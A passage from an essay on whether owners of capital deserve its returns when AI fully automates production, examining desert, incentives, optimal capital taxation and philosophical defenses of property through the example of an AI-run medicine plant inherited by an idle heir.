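The machine's marginal product is 100 units, because the medicine plant's output would fall by that much without it. The heir's is zero, because the plant would produce just as much if the heir were gone and it kept running. Clark passes over this difference when he writes that labor gets what labor creates but *capitalists* get what capital creates. The economist Joan Robinson made the point that "owning capital is not a productive activity," a line Bruenig uses against desert-based defenses of capitalism in *Desert and Capitalism Again*.

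Mulligan's calculation has the same gap, because it counts the capitalist and the tools as one participant. If they are counted separately, the tools are credited with the $9 and their owner with nothing, because the owner adds nothing in any order in which the participants could join. Mulligan acknowledges the problem, writing that marginal product goes "to factors of production, not to people". We can still use it to judge what a person deserves if that person bought the tools with deserved income, but a "layabout" who inherits them did not acquire them that way.

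A defender could answer that the heir contributes permission. The machine can't legally run without the heir's consent, and consent produces nothing without the machine, so the Shapley value gives each of them 50 units. But the heir's consent matters only because the law requires it. If the law also gave a veto to two strangers, the three people and the machine would get 25 units each, although the strangers would make no more medicine than before. The calculation assumes the heir's right to stop the plant, so it can't justify that right.

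Kershnar makes a better argument, that owners control production even when they hire others to organize it, because they delegate the decisions and approve them at some level. Improvements in a factory are therefore partly theirs. This is a fair description of an owner who chooses the manager, reads the reports and sometimes overrules a decision. But Kershnar also holds that people deserve things only on a basis that is substantially under their control, and says that choosing what, where and when to produce meets this condition. At the medicine plant the AI system makes those choices, so an heir who merely lets it carry on would not meet the condition.

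The Great Ideas (2022) instead bases a just claim to wealth on owning what produced it. Workers own their labor power and capitalists own their machines, so the heir and a bricklayer have the same kind of claim. This view explains well what is wrong with slavery, which robs people of their labor power. But it does very little to defend desert, because it makes the heir's claim to the medicine only as good as the heir's title to the plant, and people can hold a title without deserving it.

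### Building, saving, risk and discovery

Other owners have done more than this heir. They may have built the machine, saved the money that paid for it, risked losing that money, or noticed the opportunity first.

Building is the easiest to accept. Feinberg treats it as uncontroversial that a researcher who perfects a serum that prevents a disease deserves an expression of gratitude. The founder surely deserves gratitude too, and probably a good deal of money. It is harder to see why the money should be 100 units a year forever. Suppose a rival would have had an equally good plant running three years later. The founder's work then gave patients three years of medicine they would otherwise have missed, worth 300 units, but the payments continue in year forty. Desert is supposed to be proportional, and Mulligan makes a similar complaint about superstars. Katy Perry made $33 million, while plenty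 of singers who are only slightly less talented earn almost nothing.

Far more people have a claim based on saving. Suppose someone earns $100,000, deserves it, and puts it in an account that pays $4,000 a year. Mulligan argues that the saver also deserves the interest, because the money came from the saver's work and helps a borrower or company produce more. It would also be odd if people stopped deserving a reward when they exchanged it, since someone who sells a deserved prize surely deserves the cash. Kershnar doubts that waiting in itself makes someone deserving, because it isn't clear why it should matter when a person enjoys something. Kershnar thinks that if waiting counts at all, it counts because of what the savings contribute.

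Automation would somewhat weaken the argument that savers deserve their returns for waiting and going without. At 4% a year, $100,000 earns about $48,000 in ten years. If machines raised the return to 30%, the same sum would earn about $1.28 million. The saver has waited just as long and given up just as much, but the reward is almost 27 times as large. A contribution theorist can correctly say that the savings now produce more, but that is because the machines have improved. Whether people would still save for a smaller return is a question about incentives and doesn't affect how much they deserve.

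Taking a risk is a weak basis for deserving profit, though it is a popular defense of it. Suppose a venture costs 10 units and has a one-in-ten chance of paying 150, so the average profit is 5. Two investors each back one such venture. One gains 140 and the other loses 10, although they took the same risk. Bruenig uses a similar pair, along with a third person who keeps the money under a mattress and ends up richer than the unlucky investor. If taking a risk made people deserving, both investors should get the same amount, and both should do better than the person who kept the money under a mattress.

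One could reply that each investor deserved a favorable chance and got one. That seems right, but it means the winner is entitled to keep the 140 units without deserving them more than the loser does. Kershnar objects that risk has no value of its own. People who play the lottery or dig for gold where there is no sign of any take extreme risks and deserve little for it.

N. Scott Arnold defends profit by pointing to what entrepreneurs do as well as the risk they take. In his account, they find resources that are going to waste and put them to better use, and they suffer losses if they guess wrong. He argues that successful entrepreneurs deserve their profits because letting them keep the money serves the market's essential goal of using scarce resources efficiently. Kershnar replies that this bases desert on the good effects of the payment, when it should depend on what the person has done.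 Arnold's entrepreneurs have at least done something, however, and most shareholders haven't. Frank Knight wrote in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* that a company seems to separate judgment from risk, since a hired manager makes the decisions for a fixed salary while the stockholders take the risk and get the profit. Knight considered this separation only apparent, and stockholders can help choose who runs the company. But a shareholder who never votes contributes no judgment, and many shareholders never voted even long before management was automated.

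Israel Kirzner, whose finders' rule for ownership came up earlier, described entrepreneurs as alert to opportunities that others have missed. Alertness explains some profits that hard work can't. An essay from FEE, a free-market foundation, mentions businessmen who make a profit with little more labor than a few telephone calls. Alertness can also pay very well. AIER, a free-market research institute, discusses Gary Dahl, who sold rocks as pets. Dahl noticed an opportunity that nobody else had, and his customers were presumably satisfied. But a discoverer deserves credit mainly for the time until someone else would have made the discovery, so the reward for alertness, like the reward for building, can be out of proportion to the credit deserved.

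The four kinds of owner can appeal to these bases to very different degrees. An index fund buys shares in all the companies on a list, usually in proportion to their size.

| Owner | Built it | Saved for it | Took a risk | Noticed the opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Early investor | No | Usually | Yes | Often |
| Index-fund holder | No | Usually | Yes, spread over many companies | No |
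| Heir | No | No | Only with wealth that someone else earned | No |

The heir's only claim to deserve what the plant makes is that the heir bears a risk, and that claim is weak. If the plant burns down, the heir loses 1,000 units, but anyone who had received the plant would have faced the same risk.

### When AI chooses the investments

Suppose the early investor gives 100 units to an AI system, which finds the founder, reads the plans and buys the shares. The investor still saved the money and may still lose it, but did not notice the opportunity. Bruenig gives the similar example of a blind trust, whose owner gives money to a fund manager and never learns what the manager buys. The owner still receives dividends, as do foundations and people in comas.

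An investor who picked an excellent AI system when most people distrusted it might deserve some credit for good judgment. Once everyone uses the same few systems, choosing one takes little judgment. The founder's claim weakens in the same way if an AI system decides what to build and then builds it. Both can then base their claims only on saving and risk. Kershnar thinks these count only through what the money contributes, and the AI system now decides where the money goes.

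Savers who earned their money still have a modest claim. A nurse who saved part of her salary for thirty years deserves something for it that an heir doesn't, even if she didn't pick the shares herself. But under full automation nobody can earn a salary to save from, so after one generation there would be no such savers.

### Rents and inheritance

Mulligan would reduce owners' claims further by excluding economic rent, since paying it adds nothing to output. Mulligan considers several kinds of rent, from the income of unimproved land to the higher pay of good-looking surgeons, and concludes that people deserve none of them. Mulligan cites a study that found chief executives' pay rose by 2% for every 1% rise in their firms' accounting returns, whether the returns rose because of the executives' performance or because of luck.

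Income from a new drug is a harder case, because the hope of earning it may have persuaded someone to do the research. Mulligan uses the economists' term "quasi-rent" for such income and treats it as legitimate. If the founder would have gone ahead for 60 units a year, the remaining 40 would be rent, which on this view the founder doesn't deserve. After a reviewer pointed out that there are other ways to pay for drug research, Mulligan admitted to being unsure whether income from drug patents is a quasi-rent.

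Mulligan would transfer rents to people who have less than they deserve. If everyone in a competitive economy has been getting exactly what they contribute, a new rent, which produces nothing, must come out of somebody's deserved income, and the government can give it back. This argument fails under full automation, because the patients and the unemployed add no more to output than the heir does, so by the standard of contribution nobody has less than they deserve. One could say that sick people deserve medicine because they are sick, much as an ill child deserves its parents' care. Their need gives them a claim to doses, but not to the plant's profits.

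In an example from Mulligan, Tiffany gets extra income for a contribution that had nothing to do with her merit. She doesn't deserve it, but it isn't necessarily unjust for her to have it, unless it comes at the expense of someone deserving. If nobody deserves the plant's 100 units, the heir could keep them on the same terms, because even though the heir didn't earn them, nobody else has a better claim based on desert.

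Mulligan still wants to tax most inheritance away, mainly because it destroys equal opportunity. The fastest runner doesn't deserve the medal if someone hobbled the others before the start, and Mulligan thinks economic rewards likewise aren't deserved unless people start on roughly equal terms. One objection is that the founder deserved the plant and so deserves to leave it to anyone. Mulligan answers that the dead can't deserve anything because they no longer exist, but people often think a dead soldier deserves a medal. Mulligan's better answer is that deserving money doesn't mean deserving to spend it however one likes, and that the state may limit transfers that undermine fair competition.

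Mulligan is less worried about gifts. If Jimmy gives a deserved fortune to his friend Robert, the income Robert gets by investing it is undeserved, but it comes only at the expense of Jimmy, who agreed to it. The heir would therefore do better if the founder had handed over the plant the day before dying. This is strange, because the heir is equally idle either way. Mulligan can point out that Robert won't be able to pass the fortune on, and would ban gifts too if they turned out to undermine fair competition.

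Full automation makes the concern about equal opportunity more serious, because when nobody can earn a living, a person's income depends almost entirely on what they start with. It also makes an inheritance tax less useful as a remedy. Even a 100% tax wouldn't give the next generation a way to deserve shares in the machines, because it wouldn't give them any work to do.

### Was pay ever deserved?

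Some philosophers would say that workers never deserved their wages either, so the heir isn't missing anything they had. Napoletano (2024) argues in *Desert or dignity?* that a wage is one half of an exchange and not the kind of thing people can deserve. If an employee can deserve wages, then a customer who pays for seeds at a garden shop should be able to deserve the seeds, and the shopkeeper the money. People don't usually talk about purchases that way. If the shopkeeper takes the money and keeps the seeds, the broken agreement fully explains what is wrong, without any claim that the customer deserved the seeds. Napoletano thinks dignity better explains why some pay is unjust.

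A defender of desert can answer that a job takes up much more of a person's life than buying seeds does, and depends much more on what the person is like. That may be enough to make wages special, but it wouldn't make dividends special, since buying a share is a lot like buying seeds.

Christman (1988), in *Entrepreneurs, Profits, and Deserving Market Shares*, objects to the size of market rewards instead. Competition determines how much entrepreneurs and workers get, and nobody controls how many competitors they have. If a second medicine plant opened and the price halved, the first plant's owner would earn half as much for the same doses. Kershnar replies that rivals are only the setting in which someone contributes. A baseball player is worth more to a team whose substitute is bad, even though the player didn't cause the substitute's weakness. This is a good answer if contribution means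 what a team or a market would lose without someone. But it makes what people deserve depend heavily on facts about others, which fits poorly with the aboutness principle.

Bruenig says that hardly any philosophers who favor capitalism defend it by appeal to desert, though most of its other defenders do. The evidence is informal, drawn from Bruenig's own reading and many online arguments, and experiments are a better test of what the public believes. But even philosophers who take desert seriously make only limited claims. Kershnar argues that capitalism is good in one respect, because it tends to give people what they deserve, but assumes that existing property rights are permissible. Mulligan explicitly declines to defend private ownership of capital in the book, and allows that someone might make a merit-based case for socialism.

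If Bruenig is right, the medicine plant exposes a weakness that the argument from desert always had. A shareholder in a coma could collect dividends from a nineteenth-century railway without having contributed anything that year. The weakness was easier to overlook when many owners also managed their firms and most income went to people who worked. If wages make up 60 of every 100 units of an economy's output, someone who thinks people deserve their pay can still defend most of its income. As wages approach zero, that defense covers less and less of the income, and every owner becomes more like the shareholder, collecting income without contributing.

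## Do incentives still require private returns?

Incentives can justify letting an heir keep the plant's income, even if the heir neither worked for it nor deserves it, when people would otherwise stop doing something useful. Private returns are meant to encourage people to work, save, take risks, invent things and look after what they own, and automation affects each of these differently.

### Work, saving, risk and management

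Incentives to work lose their purpose under full automation, because a tax that discourages people from working then costs almost no output. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect this to make redistribution easier, since states would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to get hard work and enterprise out of them. It would remove the main cost of redistribution today, which, according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, is that people work less. It would also leave governments with few wages to tax. In their model, a tax on wages can raise at most this share of total output:

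(1 − *α*)/(1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is capital's share of income and *ε* measures how strongly people's working hours respond to pay. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum falls from 46% of output to 5% as capital's share rises from 40% to 95%.

Until then, work incentives matter, and they don't always favor the owners of machines. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones, presumably because the tax helps maintain pay for cognitive work.

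Even if robots do all the building, someone still has to give up consumption before a new machine can exist. Steel and electricity used for a second medicine plant can't also be used for an heir's swimming pool. Once machines produce everything, an economy that stops building and repairing them has no human labor to fall back on. Incentives to save may therefore matter more than they do now, although the saver doesn't have to be a private person.

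Returns also compensate people for risk, and a badly designed tax can stop them from taking it. The venture from the discussion of desert costs 10 units and has a one-in-ten chance of paying 150, for an average profit of 5. If the state takes half of the winners' profits and ignores the losers, the average falls to −2 and the venture is no longer worth backing. If the state also refunds half of each loss, the average is 2.5 and the venture is still worthwhile. Korinek and Lockwood note that this equal treatment of gains and losses is hard to implement. But a large fund that backed a thousand such ventures could expect to make about 5 on each with little risk overall, so risk is a poor reason for leaving the investment to one heir.

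People also tend to take better care of what they own. A homeowner mends the roof because she pays for the damage if it leaks. At the medicine plant, the AI system does the repairs, and a tax on profits needn't change its decisions. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows this effect of the tax in a model of firms choosing how much to automate. If one plan earns 100 and another 80, a 50% tax leaves 50 and 40, so the first is still better.

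The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that robots may work just as hard under a high tax but toward different ends, because somebody chooses their goals. Suppose the heir can disguise private hobbies as business expenses. At a 90% tax rate, spending a unit of the plant's profit on them costs the heir only 0.1 units of income, so the heir has a good reason to tell the system to make less medicine. State ownership would remove this temptation but put officials in charge of the goals. Trammell and Patel suggest that AI entrepreneurs, each watching local prices, could compete in an economy where the state owns all the capital. That would answer the old objection that central planners know too little, but voters would still have to make sure officials gave the machines good goals.

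### Rawls and Cohen on paying for cooperation

John Rawls, who doubted that anyone deserves their talents, still allowed unequal rewards. His difference principle, as *The difference principle* explains, permits inequalities only to the extent that they make the prospects of the worst-off as good as possible. Suppose equal shares would give everyone 20, a moderate tax would give owners 60 and everyone else 30, and no tax would give owners 150 and everyone else 25. The moderate tax satisfies this principle because it gives the worst-off the most.

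Cohen (1992), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, asks why the owners need 60. If they would do the same things for less, everyone else could have more than 30. The inequality is necessary only because the owners choose to hold out for it, and people who sincerely accepted Rawls's principle wouldn't do that. Cohen compares the owners to a kidnapper. Paying a ransom can be wise, but that doesn't make the payment just, and the kidnapper can't appeal to justice in asking for it (Crooked Timber, *Justice for we but not for me*, 2009).

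Defenders of Rawls reply that the principle applies to a society's major institutions, such as its tax system, and not to the choices people make within them. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Cohen answers that Rawls focused on institutions because they profoundly affect people's lives, and that a society's prevailing attitudes do too. *Reciprocity, self-interest and citizen virtue in justice as fairness* defends Rawls by arguing that the principle concerns how social positions fare over time. No individual can make the background institutions just or unjust by accepting lower pay, so people may bargain in their own interest.

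This dispute is hard to settle for a surgeon who wants high pay, because her work is tiring and forcing her to operate would take away her freedom to choose her job. Neither reason applies to the heir, since leaving the plant switched on takes no effort and the state could have someone else run it without forcing anyone to work. An heir who demands 100 units for not switching it off is much closer to the kidnapper than the surgeon is. Rawls's principle doesn't help the heir either, since the payment does nothing for the worst off if the plant would make the same medicine without the payment.

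Owners who reinvest their income have a better case, because they could have spent it on themselves. A Rawlsian may let them keep enough to give them a reason to save. Cohen would presumably ask why they won't save for less, but the state may not need to persuade them to save if it can do so itself.

### The tax that raises the most

If the worst off own nothing and live entirely on what a capital tax pays for, Rawls's principle recommends whichever tax raises the most money for them. Suppose owners keep a share *s* of their capital income, and that income before tax is proportional to *s*^*e*. The exponent *e* measures how strongly capital income responds to the share owners keep. A tax of 1 − *s* then raises an amount proportional to (1 − *s*)*s*^*e*, which is highest when

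tax rate = 1/(1 + *e*)

If *e* is 1, owners who would earn 100 untaxed earn 60 at a 40% tax, 50 at a 50% tax and 40 at a 60% tax. The revenue is 24, 25 and 24, so a 50% tax raises the most. If *e* is 0.25, owners respond much less, and an 80% tax raises the most. The formula is a special case of one by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva, in which the best tax rate is lower the more a society cares about the owners' welfare.

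Denmark provides some evidence about *e*, because it reduced its wealth tax and then abolished it. *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation* (Jakobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2020) found that wealth grew faster in the groups whose tax fell, with larger effects for the very wealthy than for the moderately wealthy. According to the Microeconomic Insights article of the same title, the long-run response was about 0.7, which in the formula gives a tax rate of about 59%. The short- and medium-run effects come from comparing real households, but the long-run number comes from a simulation fitted to those effects. Denmark also had plenty of workers throughout, so the number may be a poor guide to an economy without them.

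### When growth comes from reinvestment

The formula treats *e* as fixed, but under full automation it may grow with time. Today a country that builds more and more machines eventually runs short of people to use them, so saving more can't keep raising its growth rate. If robots can run the new machines and build others, each extra unit of capital keeps adding about as much output as the last. Output then grows as fast as owners reinvest, and in a standard model that rate is

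growth = (after-tax return − impatience)/*σ*

Impatience is the extra return people require to wait a year, and *σ* measures their reluctance to postpone consumption. If the return is 10%, impatience is 2% and *σ* = 2, the economy grows by (10 − 2)/2 = 4% a year without a tax. A 50% tax cuts the return to 5% and growth to (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5%. After 50 years, the untaxed economy is about seven times its original size and the taxed one about twice.

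Even people who live on the tax revenue can lose from this. With a 20% tax, owners would keep a return of 8% and growth would be 3%. On 100 units of capital, the 20% tax raises 2 units in the first year and the 50% tax raises 5, but after about 62 years the lower tax raises more every year. At a 50% tax, *e* in this example is about 0.5 after 20 years and 1.25 after 50, so no single rate raises the most over every period.

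How much the tax slows growth depends on what the state does with the money. Without a tax, the owners of 100 units of capital earn 10, reinvest 4 and consume 6. With the 50% tax, they keep 5, reinvest 1.5 and consume 3.5. If the state gives its 5 units to people who spend them all, capital grows by 1.5%. If the money instead goes to a public wealth fund, which holds company shares for the citizens, the fund can reinvest 2.5 units and pay out the other 2.5. Total investment is then 4 again and growth returns to 4%. Total consumption is still 6, but people other than the original owners now get 2.5 of it.

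This works only if the fund invests as well as private owners do and the government doesn't spend the capital before an election. Trammell and Patel point out that large investors tend to earn higher returns than small ones, partly because they can hire better managers, which should help a national fund. The example shows that an economy can need a lot of saving without needing rich people to do it. Anyone who argues from incentives that private owners should keep the returns therefore has to show that a public fund would save and invest less well.

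### A global tax on capital?

Trammell and Patel build on an argument by the economist Thomas Piketty, who held that because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow from generation to generation unless something like a war or strong redistribution interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, when extra capital, such as hammers, was of little use without extra workers. As the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. Once robots can use the extra hammers, this limit disappears, and capital's share of income approaches 100%.

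Income would then be at least roughly as unequal as wealth. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, if everyone has the same, to nearly 1, if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Small differences in saving would widen the gap further. If one family's wealth grows by 8% a year and another's by 5%, the ratio between them grows about seventeenfold in a century.

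Trammell and Patel conclude that a global and highly progressive tax on capital, or at least on its income, is "essentially the only way" to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They admit that it would slow growth more than a capital tax does now. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka reach a similar conclusion in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). Because AI software is easy to copy, they expect physical capital such as chips and robots to be the scarce input and its share of income to rise toward 100%. Of the proposed policies they survey, only those that apply to the ownership of this capital or the income from it reduce inequality permanently.

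Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that capital's share will get that far. That would require either machines that replace people perfectly in every task or capital that outgrows labor forever. Capital can keep outgrowing labor only if a new machine always earns more than the sum of its loss in value and the return savers demand, however many machines already exist. Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If a machine loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, it has to earn more than 33% a year. Otherwise capital eventually stops growing, perhaps when its share is 70% or 80%.

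Albrecht argues that a capital tax would mostly hurt workers as long as people still earn wages. Suppose savers insist on 5% after tax. With a 50% tax, machines have to earn 10% before tax, so people build fewer of them, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less. If savers won't accept anything below 5%, wages eventually fall by more than the tax raises, so workers would be worse off even if they received all the revenue. A global agreement could stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still consume it.

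That is a good reason to be careful with capital taxes before full automation, but the assumption about savers is extreme. It amounts to an infinitely large *e* in the long run, while the Danish estimate is 0.7. Similar models by Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd long led economists to believe that the best long-run tax on capital is zero. Straub and Werning's *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* (2022) shows that even those models don't imply this. In Judd's model, the best tax stays well above zero if *σ* is greater than 1, as in the growth example. Otherwise, the best tax may reach zero only after centuries of high taxes. Under full automation, Albrecht's argument about wages no longer applies, because there are no wages to reduce. The drawback of the tax is then slower growth, which a public fund could partly or wholly prevent.

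Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but rejects several premises they don't state: that people rather than AIs will go on owning most of the capital, that people will control the AIs, and that everyone will respect property claims of any size. Even if all these premises hold, Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax could support everyone in comfort. If output per person rose to a hundred times today's level, a 1% tax would pay everyone today's average income.

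The disagreement is partly about what the tax is for. Mowshowitz doesn't mind if other people own galaxies, as long as everyone has plenty and politics is stable, but agrees that great wealth often turns into power. If the only aim is for everyone to live well, a small tax and fast growth may be the best policy. But a small tax would do little to stop a few families from owning nearly everything, and people who worry about that may reasonably accept slower growth to prevent it.

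### Capital that can leave

A country acting alone faces a larger *e* than the whole world does, because owners can move their investments abroad as well as save less. If *e* is 0.7 for the world but 3 for a single country, the tax rate that raises the most revenue falls from 59% to 25%.

Trammell and Patel give three reasons why automation could make capital flight easier. First, higher returns would let investors shift their capital faster. They seldom move an old factory, but they can build the next one elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and when one raises its tax, the investor puts all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, it takes around a decade for the investor to have twice as much capital in the other country as in the one that raised its tax. At a 100% return, it takes less than a year. Second, automated factories don't need a skilled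 local workforce, so they can go almost anywhere. Third, some might operate in international waters or in space, where no country has the right to tax them.

Tax havens could also become much harder to control. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to banks that hid American clients. The threat worked because the Swiss economy was small. If capital alone drives growth, a haven that attracts enough capital could outgrow the countries that want to punish it. Mowshowitz is less worried about this on Earth, since powerful countries can restrict the movement of capital and pressure weaker ones. But he expects owners to flee a wealth tax in a single US state such as California.

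A country can avoid some of this by taxing things that don't move. The heir can move the plant, but the patients stay, so a tax on medicine sales still raises money. Land can't move either, and taxing it doesn't reduce its supply. But Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so even a 100% tax on that income would leave most of the inequality in place.

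### Plants that already exist

A new tax on an existing plant comes too late to discourage its construction. Suppose a founder spent 400 units on a plant now worth 1,000. The state could seize it tomorrow and the machines would make just as much medicine. But the next founder will consider the risk of losing a plant too. At a 50% risk of seizure, a similar plant is worth 500 to its founder and still worth building for 400. At a 70% risk, it is worth only 300, so nobody builds it. The state would therefore like to take existing capital once and convince everyone that it will never do so again, but the seizure itself makes that promise hard to believe.

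Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant tax on consumption can have the same effect as seizing wealth. If the state adds a 100% tax to every purchase, 100 units of wealth buy only 50 units of goods, as if the state had taken half the wealth at the start. Because the rate is the same every year, owners gain nothing by changing when they spend, so the tax doesn't discourage saving. In their model of an economy without labor, a high enough consumption tax, paid out equally to everyone, can bring consumption as close to equal as desired without reducing growth. In practice, high rates lead to evasion, and a tax on capital income then becomes a useful second-best measure. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* describes how an economist who had long preferred consumption taxes because they don't discourage saving began to reconsider after reading Saez and Stantcheva's argument that states need capital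 taxes as well.

A consumption tax also collects very little from owners who reinvest almost everything, and it leaves them in control of the machines. Korinek and Lockwood consider an extreme version, in which AI systems own all the capital and buy nothing the state can tax. They compare the state to someone harvesting a growing tree. In the simplest case, the state should take a share of the capital each year equal to the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%.

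Inheritance taxes may discourage saving less than other taxes on capital do. Trammell and Patel report that people generally care less about what they leave to their heirs than about their own future consumption, and that around half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. If the founder was saving mostly for a long retirement, a high tax on the heir would have had little effect on how much the founder saved. This weakens the argument that the heir must keep the plant so that other founders will build more, although the objection is less convincing for founders who care mainly about their families.

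### Patents when invention is cheap

Patents are a clear case of private returns meant as an incentive. Suppose a new medicine costs 500 units to develop and exclusive sales bring in 100 units a year above the cost of production. Ignoring interest, the inventor needs five years of protection to recover the development cost. If AI cuts that cost to 10 units, about five weeks is enough, and a 20-year patent pays 2,000 units for an investment of 10.

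Most of that looks like economic rent, but successful projects must also cover the cost of failed ones. If only one project in twenty succeeds, each success has to pay for 200 units of research and needs two years of protection instead of five weeks. A state can tax away true rent without losing any inventions, but Korinek and Lockwood warn that true rent is hard to distinguish from the quasi-rent that repays a risky investment.

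AI may also lower the cost of ideas long before it lowers the cost of testing them. If trials accounted for 490 of the original 500 units of cost, a free formula hardly reduces the need for protection. Even fully automated trials have to wait for patients' bodies to respond. But this is an argument for rewarding whoever pays for the tests. The law could do that by stopping rivals from relying on the results for a few years, or the state could pay for the trials itself. Neither requires 20 years of exclusive rights to the formula.

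When several AI systems are about to find the same formula, a long patent mostly rewards whichever finds it first. Nozick suggested limiting a patent to the time independent discovery would have taken, which in this case might be only months. Cheap invention could also let one company apply for patents on millions of formulas it never intends to use, and so prevent others from making them.

A patent requires the inventor to publish the invention, so abolishing patents altogether would lead owners to rely more on secrecy. Research also costs money even when machines do it. If private investors could earn 10% a year by using their computers for something else, they would use them to look for medicines only if they expected to earn about as much. Much shorter patents, with longer protection where testing is expensive, would suit these needs better than one long term for every invention.

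The heir's own patent is harder to defend, because ending it can't undo the invention of the medicine. The heir's only argument is that future inventors need to trust the state's promises. This is a reason to honor the patent until it expires, but not to give the next cheap invention the same terms.

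## Which defenses of property need no labor or desert?

Some defenses of private property don't depend on whether the owner worked for a thing, deserves it, or would stop doing something useful without it. They rest on the benefits of ownership, which gives people rules to plan around, something of their own to act on, independence from others, and protection against rulers. People in a society without human work could still need all of these, though it is less clear that anyone would need to own a whole medicine factory to get them.

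### Rules that people can plan around

Hume compared respect for property to two people rowing a boat. They row in time without having promised to, because neither gets anywhere unless the other rows too. Similarly, people learn from repeated quarrels that they benefit from leaving others' goods alone if others do the same. Queloz (2021) stresses in *Ideas as Remedies to Inconveniences* that such rules are artificial but not arbitrary, since they keep people from fighting over possessions.

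In *Of the rules, which determine property*, Hume preferred general rules that ignore merit. He thought that if each thing were to go to whoever could make the best use of it, people would never agree on who that was. Under his rules, people in a settled society acquire things by taking them first, holding them for a long time, owning whatever produced them, or inheriting them. None of these requires labor, and Hume too thought that talk of joining labor to a thing was only figurative. The heir could claim the plant by inheritance and the medicine because the plant made it.

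The rules can also protect holdings that nobody could justify. Hume held that people own what their property produces, and his examples include the fruit of a garden, the young of cattle and "the work of our slaves".

People would still need settled rules under full automation, because land, chips and automated plants would be scarce. But Hume's explanation depends on everyone gaining from everyone else's restraint. In the *Enquiry*, he imagined rational creatures too weak ever to make people feel the effects of their resentment. He thought people should treat these creatures gently but would owe them no justice, and that the creatures could keep only what people let them keep. If machines did all the work and guarded the warehouses, people without AI capital could end up in much the same position. The owners of that capital would then respect other people's belongings out of kindness or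 because the state made them, but no longer because they needed the same restraint in return.

Hume's argument also does little to show that holdings should be large. He admitted that inequality takes more satisfaction from the poor than it gives to the rich. He still rejected equal shares, because people differ in skill and effort and would soon become unequal again. He thought a government could prevent this only by discouraging both, which would make everyone poor, and by watching people so closely that it became a tyranny. The danger of poverty mostly disappears when output no longer depends on human effort, but the danger of tyranny remains.

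### Something of one's own to act on

Hegel argues in *Philosophy of Right* (1820) that a person needs property to give their freedom an external form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with the example of a sculptor and a block of marble. While the sculptor only imagines a statue, nothing can go wrong with it. Once she starts carving, her plan becomes real, and she has to take responsibility for how it turns out.

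Hegel denied that the point of property is to satisfy needs, so his argument holds up fairly well under full automation. Someone whom machines fed and housed for free would still lack something if they had nothing they could alter, spoil or give away. They might miss having such things more than people without them do now, because they would have no job in which to carry out their plans.

*Designing Journeys to the Social World* discusses a common reading of Hegel, on which free personality requires at least a minimal amount of property. The article objects that this reading relies too heavily on one chapter about the individual, and Hegel did see ownership as a stage in learning to act for the wider good. Neither interpretation requires a lot of property. A home, a workshop and perhaps a personal AI system would give most people plenty to act on.

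An heir who decides which diseases the plant should treat could compare it to the sculptor's marble. That comparison gives the heir some claim to keep running the plant, but hardly to all of its income. The heir in the original case doesn't even choose the plant's goals. If everyone needs property to develop as a person, a system in which a few people own almost everything fails by Hegel's standard.

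### Independence from other people's power

Immanuel Kant also connected property with agency. He thought it would be an affront to people who can pursue purposes if no arrangement ever let them use things as their own. But because a claim to a field imposes a duty on everyone else, he concluded that the claim is only provisional until people live under a constitution that settles ownership fairly for all. The heir therefore can't reject a fair property law on the grounds that the founder's title is older.

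Writers in the republican tradition understand freedom as not being under someone else's control. Aristotle thought poor workers were too preoccupied with their needs to be citizens. Modern republicans tend instead to start from the view that every adult resident should be a citizen, and conclude that each should own something.

The British economist James Meade wrote in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964) that a man with property can "snap his fingers" at those he relies on for an income. Someone who spends 10 units a year and has savings of 50 can refuse bad offers for five years. Savings of 5,000 would last 500 years, which would add hardly anything to that person's independence but could give them great power over others.

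Under full automation, people without property couldn't depend on employers, so they would depend on the state or on the owners of machines. A government can pay them an income, but it can also threaten to stop. Shares that pay the same income are somewhat safer, because the government would have to take them away openly. This is a good argument for giving everyone some capital, but it also counts against the heir if patients can't get the medicine anywhere else.

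*Property and Freedom* draws on the philosopher Simone de Beauvoir to raise a similar objection to Hume, that a theory of property is inadequate if it lets inequality interfere with freedom. It also gives a Humean answer, that without property rules there would be no freedom, only violence. This answer shows that people need property rules, but not that the rules must allow holdings of any size.

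### What Meade expected from automation

Meade gave his account in lectures in Stockholm in May 1964. Employers use wages to judge how scarce labor is, and workers live on them. If automation makes labor plentiful, a low wage encourages employers to use it efficiently but leaves workers poor. Meade had studied this conflict in Mauritius, an overpopulated island where the efficient wage was very low and a few sugar estates owned most of the good land. He feared that automation could turn Britain into a richer version of Mauritius.

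The share of all income that goes to the richest people is

*p*(1 − *q*) + *lq*

where *q* is labor's share of income, *p* is the rich group's share of property income, and *l* is its share of earnings. Meade estimated that the top 5% in Britain in 1959 received 66% of property income and 17% of earnings. If *q* is 85%, they get about 24% of all income, and if it falls to 75%, they get 29%. If nobody earned anything and ownership stayed the same, they would get 66%.

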